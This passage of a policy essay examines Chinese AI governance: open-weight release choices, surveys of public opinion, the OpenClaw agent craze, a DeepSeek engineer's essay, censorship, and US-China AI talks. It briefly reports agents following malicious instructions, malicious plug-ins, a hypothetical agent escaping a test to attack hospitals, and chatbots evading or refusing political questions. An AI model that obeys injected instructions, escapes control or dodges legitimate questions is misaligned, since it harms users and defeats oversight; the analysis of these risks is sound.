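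**Not releasing the model** prevents public misuse for as long as the weights stay secret. But outsiders may never learn what the model can do, and engineers could still use it internally to build its successor. The company would have spent heavily on a product it can't sell, and a rival might release a similar model a few months later. Security officials may accept this loss for a model they consider a national asset, but a start-up is unlikely to withhold its model without compensation or an order.

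For this model, combining approaches makes more sense than relying on one. The company could first give defenders access through its servers, and publish the weights only when the attacks it had found no longer worked on most important systems. That might take a year, while competitors release models every few weeks. A voluntary threshold will probably fail at this point unless competitors face the same one.

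### The American security critique and the reply

People in Washington also disagree about these models, because open-source AI is now "overwhelmingly dominated" by Chinese companies, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI*. The most detailed security critique is *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler argues that Chinese models threaten the United States in two ways. The Chinese Communist Party can use them directly for surveillance, hacking and military purposes, and they can spread abroad through free weights and low prices until other countries depend on them.

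Remler thinks this dependence gives the party leverage and carries the party's ideology, along with security weaknesses, into foreign software, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". He also wants Americans to consider more than how far China is behind, because a model that can run a cyberattack on its own is dangerous whether or not an American model could do it better.

That last argument is sound, and it applies to American open models too. Remler's evidence on safeguards is also worrying. He reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. But this shows weak protection against manipulation, which can result from haste or understaffing as easily as from the party's wishes. Remler accepts that any capable model without good safeguards carries some of the risks, but he blames the most significant ones on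 China's political system.

Open weights weaken part of his case. An American company can run a Chinese model on its own computers without sending data to China, test it for political bias and retrain it, and Beijing can't switch that copy off. His argument about dependence is stronger for future versions, since a company that has built its products around Qwen will want the next one. The October draft would give the ministries a legal means of withholding that version.

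American industry has mainly warned of the economic harm that restrictions could do. As some in Washington discussed sanctions and liability for companies that host Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Many signatories have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them computers. Still, an essay in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion, that punishing Chinese laboratories might benefit America's frontier AI companies but would probably hurt the economy as a whole. It argues that access to hardware matters more in the contest than the models do.

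The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. Remler makes six recommendations, and none is a general ban on Chinese models. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June 2026 it had published only three, all weeks or months late. He also wants other agencies to issue security alerts and run classified tests, and cloud companies to follow good practice when they host models from developers they don't trust. Companies that oppose broad restrictions could support most of these recommendations, as could Chinese users who want to know whether a free model is safe to install.

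## Public opinion and the limits of open argument

Officials, experts and companies have done most of the arguing about slowing AI, passing a national law and releasing model weights. The public has taken little part, although people in China use AI at work more than people in most other countries. Surveys give some idea of what they think, and two episodes in 2026 showed how they discuss AI among themselves.

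### What the surveys found

In March and April 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59% agreed across all the countries. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* reports that more than 85% agreed in China, compared with less than 45% in the United States.

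Other polls also find optimism, but the numbers vary a lot. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) cites a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which 54% of Chinese respondents embraced greater use of AI. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) promotes a 69% figure without naming the survey. It suggests that legal safeguards are one reason for the optimism, which gives the government part of the credit.

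People are more worried about work. In a survey by Tencent and Fudan University, more respondents feared losing out to people who know AI better than feared losing their jobs to AI itself, according to China News Service's *AI会不会抢走工作？* (2026).

| Survey | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | March–April 2025; 23,216 adults in 30 countries | AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% agreed |
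| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 2025; 48,340 people in 47 countries, online | Trusting AI's output and sharing information with it at work | 73% were willing |
| Edelman | Published November 2025 | Greater use of AI | 54% embraced it, against 17% in the US |
| Tencent and Fudan | Published August 2026; no sample size in the news report | Losing out to people who know AI better | 62.0% worried |
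| Tencent and Fudan | The same | Losing their job to AI | 54.3% worried |
| Unnamed survey promoted by Xinhua | September 2026 | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% agreed |
| The Paper, a state-backed news outlet | March 2024; over two-thirds of respondents under 35 | AI's continued development might lead to loss of control | 63% agreed |

The recent polls in the table don't cover catastrophe, so the evidence on it is older and weaker. Concordia AI concluded in 2024 that no poll on frontier risks had a representative sample. It also noted that The Paper had neither explained what "loss of control" meant nor asked respondents to weigh the danger against the benefits.

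Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, however, describes an earlier poll in which students at elite universities ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. The two results are compatible, because someone can think that AI might escape control and still expect a nuclear war to be deadlier.

About 80% of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and about 85% wanted the government to regulate it. In other countries, optimists about AI tend to want less regulation. Optimism about AI in China is therefore poor evidence that the public would object to stricter rules.

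### How far to trust the answers

Most of these figures probably overstate enthusiasm for AI in China as a whole. Online surveys in emerging economies tend to overrepresent young, urban and educated people, as Stanford HAI warns about the Melbourne survey. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. This supports the gap between China and the West, but it doesn't show what people who never go online think of AI.

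Political caution may also raise the scores. People in China can't be sure who will see their answers, and the government promotes AI as a national project, so praising it is the safe response. But caution is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Indonesians are about as excited about AI and can criticise their government's technology policy much more freely. Caution would probably have a larger effect on answers about whether the Communist Party can be trusted to use AI well.

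The students also rated surveillance as their greatest concern about AI, ahead of misinformation and existential risk. This answer is politically awkward, though they may have been thinking of companies as well as the state. It suggests that a survey can reveal worries that seldom appear in the Chinese press.

A different objection, from an essay in Asterisk, is that optimism and fear can produce the same survey answer. More than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the attitude that grew out of those years as a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards every new opportunity because they expect no help if they miss it. A worker with this attitude might call AI beneficial, just as an earlier generation said the same of learning English. In one survey the essay cites, 95% of respondents were willing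 to accept AI, while 49% believed it would replace jobs.

The Tencent and Fudan results fit this explanation quite well. Skilled AI users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an index of personal anxiety and 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could adapt. Ipsos's data fit it less well. Its survey asked about excitement and nervousness separately, and China was among the most excited countries, while fewer than half of Chinese respondents said they were nervous. Fear is evidently part of Chinese enthusiasm for AI, but there is little reason to think it is most of it.

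### The lobster craze

People acted on their enthusiasm for AI when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through China in early 2026. Thousands, including retirees, office workers and housewives, queued outside technology companies to have engineers install it on their phones. Because an agent acts on its own, a mistake or an attack can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer.

The official warnings about the OpenClaw agent in February and March covered more than leaked data. CNCERT also warned of malicious plug-ins and the agent's tendency to misread what users wanted. In its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster mascot, the Ministry of State Security added that the agent could spread misinformation.

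These warnings reached far more people than safety advice usually does. The manual's title got its million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* article about CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times, as AI Safety in China reports. Some of this attention was probably amusement at the unusual sight of an intelligence service joking about lobsters.

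It is less clear that the advice changed what people did. Asterisk says they rushed to install OpenClaw despite the warnings, and argues that the government benefits from such crazes but cannot steer them. Nobody has published figures on how many users removed the agent or changed its settings.

The authorities responded to the craze with instructions and didn't try to stop it. CNCERT wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. Researchers at Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing released a tool for checking installations, and others found a flaw and published a fix. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, said a good agent should be capable and also "an honest risk communicator". Newspapers and officials were now discussing a technical danger, and people were joking about it, without having to criticise the party.

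### Liu Shengyu's essay

Liu Shengyu works at DeepSeek, where he writes kernels, the small programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, he published an essay on his personal WeChat blog about living alongside AI with superhuman abilities. He expected AI to write kernels as well as he could within six months to a year. After that, he might have to work as a "mecha pilot", directing agents that did his old job.

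Liu kept working because of the race between companies. He reasoned that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would still improve and end his career. He wrote that when everyone is so fixated on destroying themselves, he has no choice but to join in. This is a bleak argument for an employee of China's most admired AI company to publish, and it resembles the one American developers give for continuing to build systems they fear.

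Liu thought society might end up either communist or like *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game about a city run by corporations. Under communism, AI would raise everyone's standard of living. He cut his description of this outcome short, writing "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". In the *Cyberpunk* outcome, a few companies would keep the best AI for a tiny minority. Liu believed that open and cheap models could make this less likely, but he didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide them. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies".

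The essay drew more than 100,000 views in two days, largely because of that comparison, according to *中 딥시크 개발자* (2026) on the South Korean site iNews24. On 15 September Liu wrote that attacking Anthropic had not been his main purpose and that the views were his own. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) found that the essay was still online on 18 September and had received sympathetic coverage in several Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai. DeepSeek had neither defended Liu nor asked him to take the essay down.

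Commenters on the viral post overwhelmingly supported it. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI as alarmism. Zhang finds this worrying because these are the Chinese who know the American AI community best, and they are starting to believe that only hostility to China motivates it. They are not a fair sample of Chinese engineers, but if many engineers share the view, people in China will be less likely to believe foreign warnings about AI, even when the evidence is good.

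Liu wrote freely about superhuman AI, a destructive race and the loss of his own profession. He stopped and mentioned the censors when he began to describe communism, the party's official goal.

### What people can argue about

Technical danger has been an acceptable subject for years, even in the party's own publications. In late 2023, Gao Wen raised the possibility in two party newspapers that artificial general intelligence could lead to the "extinction of humanity", according to Concordia AI. Liu was also not the first person at DeepSeek to sound pessimistic. His colleague Chen Deli said publicly in 2025 that he viewed AI's possible impact on society negatively, according to Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively*.

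Child safety is even easier to argue about openly, because the government has already banned virtual partners for minors and parents who want stricter rules are asking for more of the same.

Jobs are a more delicate subject, but economists discuss them openly. ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026) reports that some think state support for AI could weaken the economy. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, contrasts their warnings with cheerful articles in *People's Daily* about new work in data labelling and AI video. On 23 October the State Council addressed part of the concern by telling local governments to be careful about how widely and how quickly they bring AI into industries that employ many workers. Farquharson considers it new for a body of this authority to call so clearly for slower adoption, though the policy still favours spreading AI. Chinese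 leaders have therefore asked for a slower pace to protect jobs, but they have not done so to prevent loss of control.

Criticism of foreign companies carries the least risk. When Anthropic published a policy paper on China in May 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attacked the company's motives. Global Times responded in much the same way to Amodei's essay in September.

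### What they cannot argue about

The party's own use of AI is public knowledge. The AI+ plan promotes AI for law enforcement, and the editor-in-chief of *China Daily* has written in the party journal *Qiushi* about using it to produce propaganda. Researchers at a police university have described a way to tell which apps a phone is running from its faint electromagnetic signals, even when the phone is locked or offline. Chinese authors can write about such capabilities as achievements, but they can't publish a sustained argument that the state should not have them.

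People outside the mainland's censorship system make that argument instead. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines how these systems affect human rights. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) warns that AI lets censors go beyond deleting posts and shape how people think.

The same limits apply to Chinese chatbots. HRIC (2026), a monthly report by the group Human Rights in China, describes asking Moonshot's Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping and the party, and to explain what happened on 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. The model avoided the questions and suggested another topic, but gave a direct and detailed assessment of Donald Trump. This was a small test. Foreign models have a milder version of the problem. Meta's Oversight Board tested ten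 leading models from several countries and found that they refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% of those involving more permissive countries.

The evidence on organised opposition to AI is more indirect. Chinese law makes it hard to found an independent group, so a campaign against AI would face obstacles whatever its message. The history of the 1990s layoffs also suggests limits on how far people could discuss jobs. Asterisk says that censors removed most records of the suffering the layoffs caused, or that official accounts left it out. An economist can predict unemployment, but urging workers to resist it together would be the kind of organising the party has long treated as a threat.

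Nobody can be sure where the limits are. In July 2026 a platform apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the party's anniversary. HRIC also cites a blogger who could find no logic in which readers' comments the automatic filters removed. If even loyal propaganda can be blocked, cautious writers will avoid many subjects that censors might have allowed.

### Reading what gets published

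An expert who says nothing about surveillance may approve of it, may never have thought about it or may fear losing their job. Readers can't tell which from the published record. The same problem affects the debate over slowing AI, because scientists have reason not to contradict the foreign ministry.

Published dissent is also hard to interpret. Censors may have left Liu's essay up because it praised open Chinese models and insulted an American rival, or because they saw a programmer's reflections as harmless. They had probably noticed it after five days and coverage in state-owned media. Its survival is good evidence that the authorities could tolerate it, but much weaker evidence that they agreed with its pessimism.

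A statement tends to be better evidence of its author's beliefs when making it is risky. Liu's attack on Anthropic carried little risk for him in China, so it is weaker evidence of his convictions than his admission that he is taking part in a destructive race. Using official vocabulary also carries little risk. China Media Project cautions against treating Chinese companies' pledges on *anquan* as proof that they share foreign researchers' fears, because the word also covers political control.

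Foreign accounts have their own bias. Human rights groups look for censorship and report the cases they find, so their work shows that limits exist but not how often an ordinary argument about AI gets past the censors.

Comparing a person's statements from different years can reveal more than a single quotation. Gao Wen wrote about extinction in party newspapers in 2023, but in December 2026 he told the Hong Kong forum that development was paramount. He may have changed his mind, or always held both views. He may also have judged that talking about extinction in public was no longer useful once American companies had begun to ask for a slowdown.

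## Does China act as a single actor on AI?

Gao Wen's apparent change of tone is what one would expect if a single centre in Beijing set the line on AI and everyone else followed it. Many foreigners see China this way, as one decision-maker with one set of aims. The case for this unitary-actor view rests on how the party is organised. The party appoints and can remove the people who run ministries, courts, state laboratories and leading universities. Because Xi Jinping heads both party and state, he can in principle settle disputes between ministries.

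The centre can also end an argument. It halted Ant Group's listing, and scientists avoid contradicting it once it has settled on a view.

The view that China acts as a single actor on AI is compatible with disagreement within the country. A company's employees disagree too, but a competitor can usually ignore them and watch what the chief executive does. A foreign government that accepts this view should study Xi's speeches and the AI+ plan, and needn't pay much attention to Zeng Yi or Zhou Hui.

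### Fragmented authoritarianism

Political scientists who study Chinese policymaking often start from a model in which power is divided among many state bodies. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg examined how the state decided on large energy projects, including offshore oil and the Three Gorges Dam. Below the top leaders, power was split among ministries and provinces, many of which had the same rank. Bodies of equal rank cannot give each other orders, so a project that needed several of them went ahead only after long bargaining, and any of them could delay it.

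The model became known as fragmented authoritarianism. The system is still authoritarian, because the top leaders can overrule anyone. But they have little time, and most decisions never reach them.

Andrew Mertha updated the model in a 2009 article in *The China Quarterly*. He compared three disputes over dams and found that outsiders such as journalists, independent organisations and officials from marginal agencies had begun to join the bargaining. In the Sichuan city of Dujiangyan, heritage officials and reporters helped stop a dam near an ancient irrigation system. At Pubugou, in the same province, tens of thousands of people protested, but the state still built the dam. Outsiders did best when they had allies in the government and an argument that officials could repeat. Concordia AI's seat in the working group on safety standards is an example of an outsider gaining influence this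 way.

### What each view predicts

Only divided power to decide directly contradicts the view that China acts as a single actor on AI. Power is divided when the CAC needs another ministry's signature, or when an agency can delay a law that others want. Even officials who agree may fail to act because nobody knows whose job it is. Chinese scientists disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but people hold different opinions under every kind of government, including very centralised ones. Such differences bear on whether China acts as a single actor when they reach someone who can decide.

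| Situation | If China acts as one | If power is divided |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry drafts a strict rule | The final rule follows the leaders' aims | Agencies and companies bargain, and the rule softens where they object most |
| A bill moves slowly | The leaders don't want it yet | Agencies can't agree, even if the leaders want it |
| Foreigners make a proposal | Officials, state media and experts give one answer | Different bodies give different answers |
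| The leaders make an agreement abroad | Agencies soon start to carry it out | It stalls while they work out who is responsible |

Both views can explain almost anything after the fact, because a supporter can always say that the centre secretly wanted whatever happened, or that a quarrel between ministries caused any delay. The predictions are therefore useful only if a wrong prediction counts as evidence against the view it came from.

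The drafting of the AI companion rules fits the view that power in China is divided better than the view that China acts as a single actor. Agencies dropped the duty that would have cost companies most, though the leaders are not known to have changed their aims between the draft and the final version. What happened after the rules were final fits divided power less well. Lieberthal and Oksenberg found that bargaining usually continues after a decision, but there was little sign of it here, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down their character-making features before the deadline.

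The national AI law is harder to interpret. Xi asked for faster lawmaking on AI in April 2025, but a year later the legislature's plan still listed the law as a project for further research. This seems to count against the view that China acts as a single actor, unless Xi was satisfied with smaller steps such as the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law. Ministries may be fighting over jurisdiction, but that is only a guess, and it is also possible that nobody has worked out what the law should say.

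China's response to Dario Amodei's pacing proposal fits the unitary-actor view best. State media and the foreign ministry objected within two days, and no prominent Chinese expert is known to have endorsed the plan. Xue Lan's doubts about safeguards in Hong Kong were a difference of opinion, and he has no power to set the pace of AI development. However, this was an easy test of the view. It is hard to think of a Chinese agency that would gain from the proposal's chip controls, so even a badly divided government would probably have rejected it.

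### The US-China AI talks, from Beijing to Shenzhen

The AI talks between China and the United States are a better test, because the leaders endorsed them and left other people to make them work.

US and Chinese officials had tried talks once before, meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the new talks, attributes the lapse mainly to staffing, because diplomats and White House generalists ran the channel without involving the institutions that understood frontier models or had authority over them.

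Xi and President Trump revived the idea at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start new talks on AI safety. At first only Beijing announced this as a formal result. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials presumably see this too, which gives them a reason to limit what their experts say.

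The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, when Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. The meeting focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). A spokesman for China's commerce ministry later called it the first AI dialogue held under the trade negotiations, with He and Bessent as lead officials, state broadcaster CCTV reported. Bessent said they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and hackers who don't work for any state, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal.

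The leaders confirmed the plan that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical but differ in two places:

- **The name.** The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council an "AI Dialogue".
- **The date.** The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026".

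The difference in names is less important than it looks. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean that the talks are about machines far cleverer than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government evidently didn't feel bound by this, since in Xinhua's Chinese account of their next meeting, Trump talks about superintelligence and Xi about artificial intelligence.

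The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. They want the two sides to get used to talking before an emergency.

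In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that month's dialogue in Shenzhen would cover sharing testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

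Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, three days after the United States had tightened its chip restrictions again. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI *anquan* risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most concrete result was the understanding on military AI. Bessent said it covered only the launch of any "major military operation", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention this understanding.

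It is unclear whether the two governments held the dialogue in November. He Lifeng sat in on the leaders' meeting and Bessent had travelled to Shenzhen for it, so the two lead officials could easily have talked. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's later remarks mention a separate session, the exchange of testing methods or a working alert channel. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the dialogue, or held a session without publicising it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

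### Who could carry out the agreement

The Asia Society attributes the slow start to what it calls an expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people with power don't know how to test frontier models, and the experts who do have little influence. The analysis predates the September agreement, but its map of agencies shows how many the two governments would need to involve.

| Task | China | United States | Main difficulty |
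|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the talks | He Lifeng, with the commerce ministry | Bessent, at the Treasury | Both work mainly on trade and finance |
| Testing models | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others | CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | None of them can stop a release |
| Cyber incidents | CAC, CNCERT, Ministry of Public Security | Cybersecurity and intelligence agencies | Each side suspects the other of hacking it |
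| Biological and nuclear misuse | No clear lead | Energy Department and its laboratories | The United States has classified tests, but China has no obvious counterpart |
| Diplomacy | Foreign ministry | State Department | Neither runs domestic AI policy |
| Military AI | People's Liberation Army | Defense Department | China's army works through separate channels |

If an agent built by a Chinese company escaped from a test and started attacking hospital computers in Ohio, the attack could spread to many more hospitals in a few hours. The company would probably notice first. If it followed the standards committee's emergency guide, it would report to regulators, most likely the CAC and the CNCERT response team. The CAC works under a party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The Asia Society expects warnings from the CAC to reach the top quickly through him. But He Lifeng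 handles contact with Washington, and he has no authority over the CAC. The report would have to go up one chain of command and down another before anyone warned the Americans, unless the two governments had already agreed on a shortcut.

The American side has a similar problem. CAISI would understand the technical report best, but Bessent's small staff at the Treasury leads the talks. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for a while. Its agreements with American developers are voluntary. An executive order in June created classified tests of advanced models' hacking abilities, with up to 30 days of access before release, but companies can decline them.

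Putting AI inside the trade talks has a clear advantage over the 2024 Geneva talks because the negotiators are more senior. He Lifeng is a Politburo member and Bessent has the president's confidence, whereas a regional department of China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva. But AI safety now depends on how the trade negotiations go. Michelle Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI dialogue could end too. Either government may also be tempted to trade a safety promise for concessions on soybeans or chips.

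The Asia Society expects the dialogue to take one or two years and to start with risks both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. It suggests the dialogue could push China to concentrate model testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them real powers. That would be a large change, since American officials have barely engaged with CnAISDA's experts so far.

The talks don't fit neatly with either view of China. If Xi's word were enough, officials in Beijing would probably have named the people who answer the alert line by now. But they may have done so privately, or Washington may be causing the delay. Xi may also have mainly wanted calmer relations with Trump, in which case he already has them and the lack of detail doesn't bother him.

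The Asia Society's appendix describes China's system as "fragmented by design". Since the 2022 party congress, it argues, Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Cai Qi is involved in cyberspace and security, Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning, He Lifeng oversees finance and trade, and Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, oversees industry. None of them controls all of AI policy, and each can check the others.

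If this is right, the two views are less opposed than they seem, because power below Xi is divided by his own choice and he could put one person in charge if AI became urgent enough. But the division may not be by design. Responsibility for AI is also scattered in Washington, where nobody planned it. AI affects trade, policing, medicine and war, so several ministries would have a claim to it under any leader.

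### Whether outsiders see too much pluralism

Sceptics fairly object to claims of Chinese pluralism on the grounds that foreigners who write about Chinese AI safety mostly meet the Chinese experts who want to meet them. These experts speak English, attend conferences abroad and often share their visitors' worries. A visitor who spends a week with Tsinghua professors and Concordia AI may conclude that many people in Beijing worry about losing control of AI, but would get a different impression from a week with provincial officials who have to meet AI+ targets.

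The Asia Society gives this objection some support. It warns that some of the most important people in Chinese AI policy may rarely deal with foreigners, and that the ministries that send negotiators can't direct the security agencies, the army or the economic planners. The foreign ministry relies on outside scholars for its knowledge of AI, and several of them belong to the same small network. Foreigners may therefore hear one group's opinions twice, first from the scholars and then from the diplomats they advise.

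A second objection is that Lieberthal and Oksenberg described the China of the 1980s, when the leaders shared power far more than they do today. Xi has since shifted power from the ministries to the party's commissions, so their model, which is based on studies of dams and oil wells, may exaggerate how much an agency can resist him.

Both objections weaken claims about opinion more than claims about power. Meeting the wrong people can mislead a visitor about what Chinese officials think, but it can't explain why five agencies signed the companion rules or why the final version differed from the draft. Both versions are public, so anyone can compare them. But bargaining over chatbots is weak evidence of who would decide whether to slow frontier AI. A decision that important would almost certainly go to Xi, so the unitary-actor view is probably close to the truth there.

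### The argument that America cannot slow down

The unitary-actor view matters most in an argument that Thompson says he often hears about AI safety:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. America can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. So America can't slow down.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't make the machine in the first premise any safer. Someone who believes that premise and carries on anyway has decided who should cause the disaster but still expects it to happen.

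**The first premise** is about AI, not China, but it affects the rest of the argument. Its proponents often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that this dynamic is real. Its strength depends on how dangerous the two governments think AI is.

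Suppose that China has agreed to slow down and America is deciding whether to race ahead alone. America would gain 10 points from the lead and lose 1,000 from a loss of control. If racing adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of losing control, the expected loss is 5 points and America should race. If it adds 2 percentage points, the expected loss is 20 points and America should slow down too. The same calculation applies to China. So if both governments believed the higher figure, neither would want to race against a country that had really slowed, and their problem would be how to trust each other.

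The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it matters what Chinese scientists tell their leaders. Zheng Nanning and Andrew Yao are in effect trying to raise Beijing's estimate of the danger, and a higher estimate would make a deal easier to keep.

The second premise depends on how much America would lose by falling behind. Bessent has said that it would all be over if America fell behind, because a China with superintelligence could wreck America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep it permanently subservient. Strategists call such power a decisive strategic advantage. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would provide it, and says that people who work on nuclear security have great difficulty accepting the idea. If he is right, coming second would be damaging but not fatal, and a government could weigh the risk of a slowdown against other risks.

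The premise also doesn't distinguish short slowdowns from long ones. American developers have already delayed some work without an agreement with China, by weeks in Anthropic's case. Bessent himself said in September, when asked about rogue agents, that American laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. In November he called for them to keep their lead and guessed that China was many years behind in chips. If he is right, America has some room to slow down. The premise becomes more plausible as the pause gets longer, especially if it lasts several years.

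Martin Chorzempa adds that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers in alignment and security as well as capability. If the leader slows down, a follower may also slow somewhat because it has less to copy. But it would also catch up, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Only the third premise depends on the unitary-actor view. It is accurate as of December 2026, since no Chinese leader has offered to slow frontier development and the government has rejected the American proposals. But it is much weaker as a permanent fact about China. Sheehan says that Americans fit every incident and mathematical breakthrough into a story about approaching human-level AI, while China's leaders consider new evidence without having settled on a conclusion. He thinks they value AI more than any other technology, but chiefly as a way to improve manufacturing, science and other industries.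 Leaders who want AI for factories could change their minds about very large models after a serious accident, and might give up less by doing so than Americans assume.

Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, has what he calls "sort of a hot take": he thinks the people building AI in the West got their idea of the future from science fiction they read when they were young. Some Americans may therefore think Beijing is pursuing superhuman AI when that goal is mostly their own. This is a useful warning, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody in China wants superhuman AI, since DeepSeek's founder clearly does.

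A Chinese official can make the same argument in reverse, saying that China can't slow down unless America does, and that America won't. He could cite the new chip restrictions and Trump, who said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. An American would object that Congress has several bills on AI, that a thousand people in the industry have asked for a slower pace, and that the president doesn't speak for everyone. The objection is correct, and a Chinese scientist could similarly object that Beijing doesn't speak for everyone in China.

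Disagreement in China therefore makes the third premise a forecast rather than a certainty. It also means foreign governments can try to influence the outcome. They can share evidence of dangerous incidents with people who brief the leadership. They can also propose limits without attaching measures against China, which would show how much of the opposition is to slowing down and how much is to Amodei's terms.

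The Chinese experts who want a ban on superintelligence can't impose one, and the ministries with the most power have other priorities. An American president who slowed down AI development in the hope that experts like Andrew Yao would persuade the Chinese government to do the same would be taking a large risk. Even if China promised to slow down, the promise would be hard to verify, because inspectors would need to know what is running in data centres that both countries treat as secret.

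China would be easier to reach an AI agreement with if it were a single actor, though Americans who see it that way usually cite this as a reason to race. If Xi can settle any question alone, a deal needs only his consent, and the agencies will make companies comply. If the agencies instead bargain over everything, he might agree to a limit and find a year later that the planners had exempted industry, the army had exempted itself and no one had informed start-ups.
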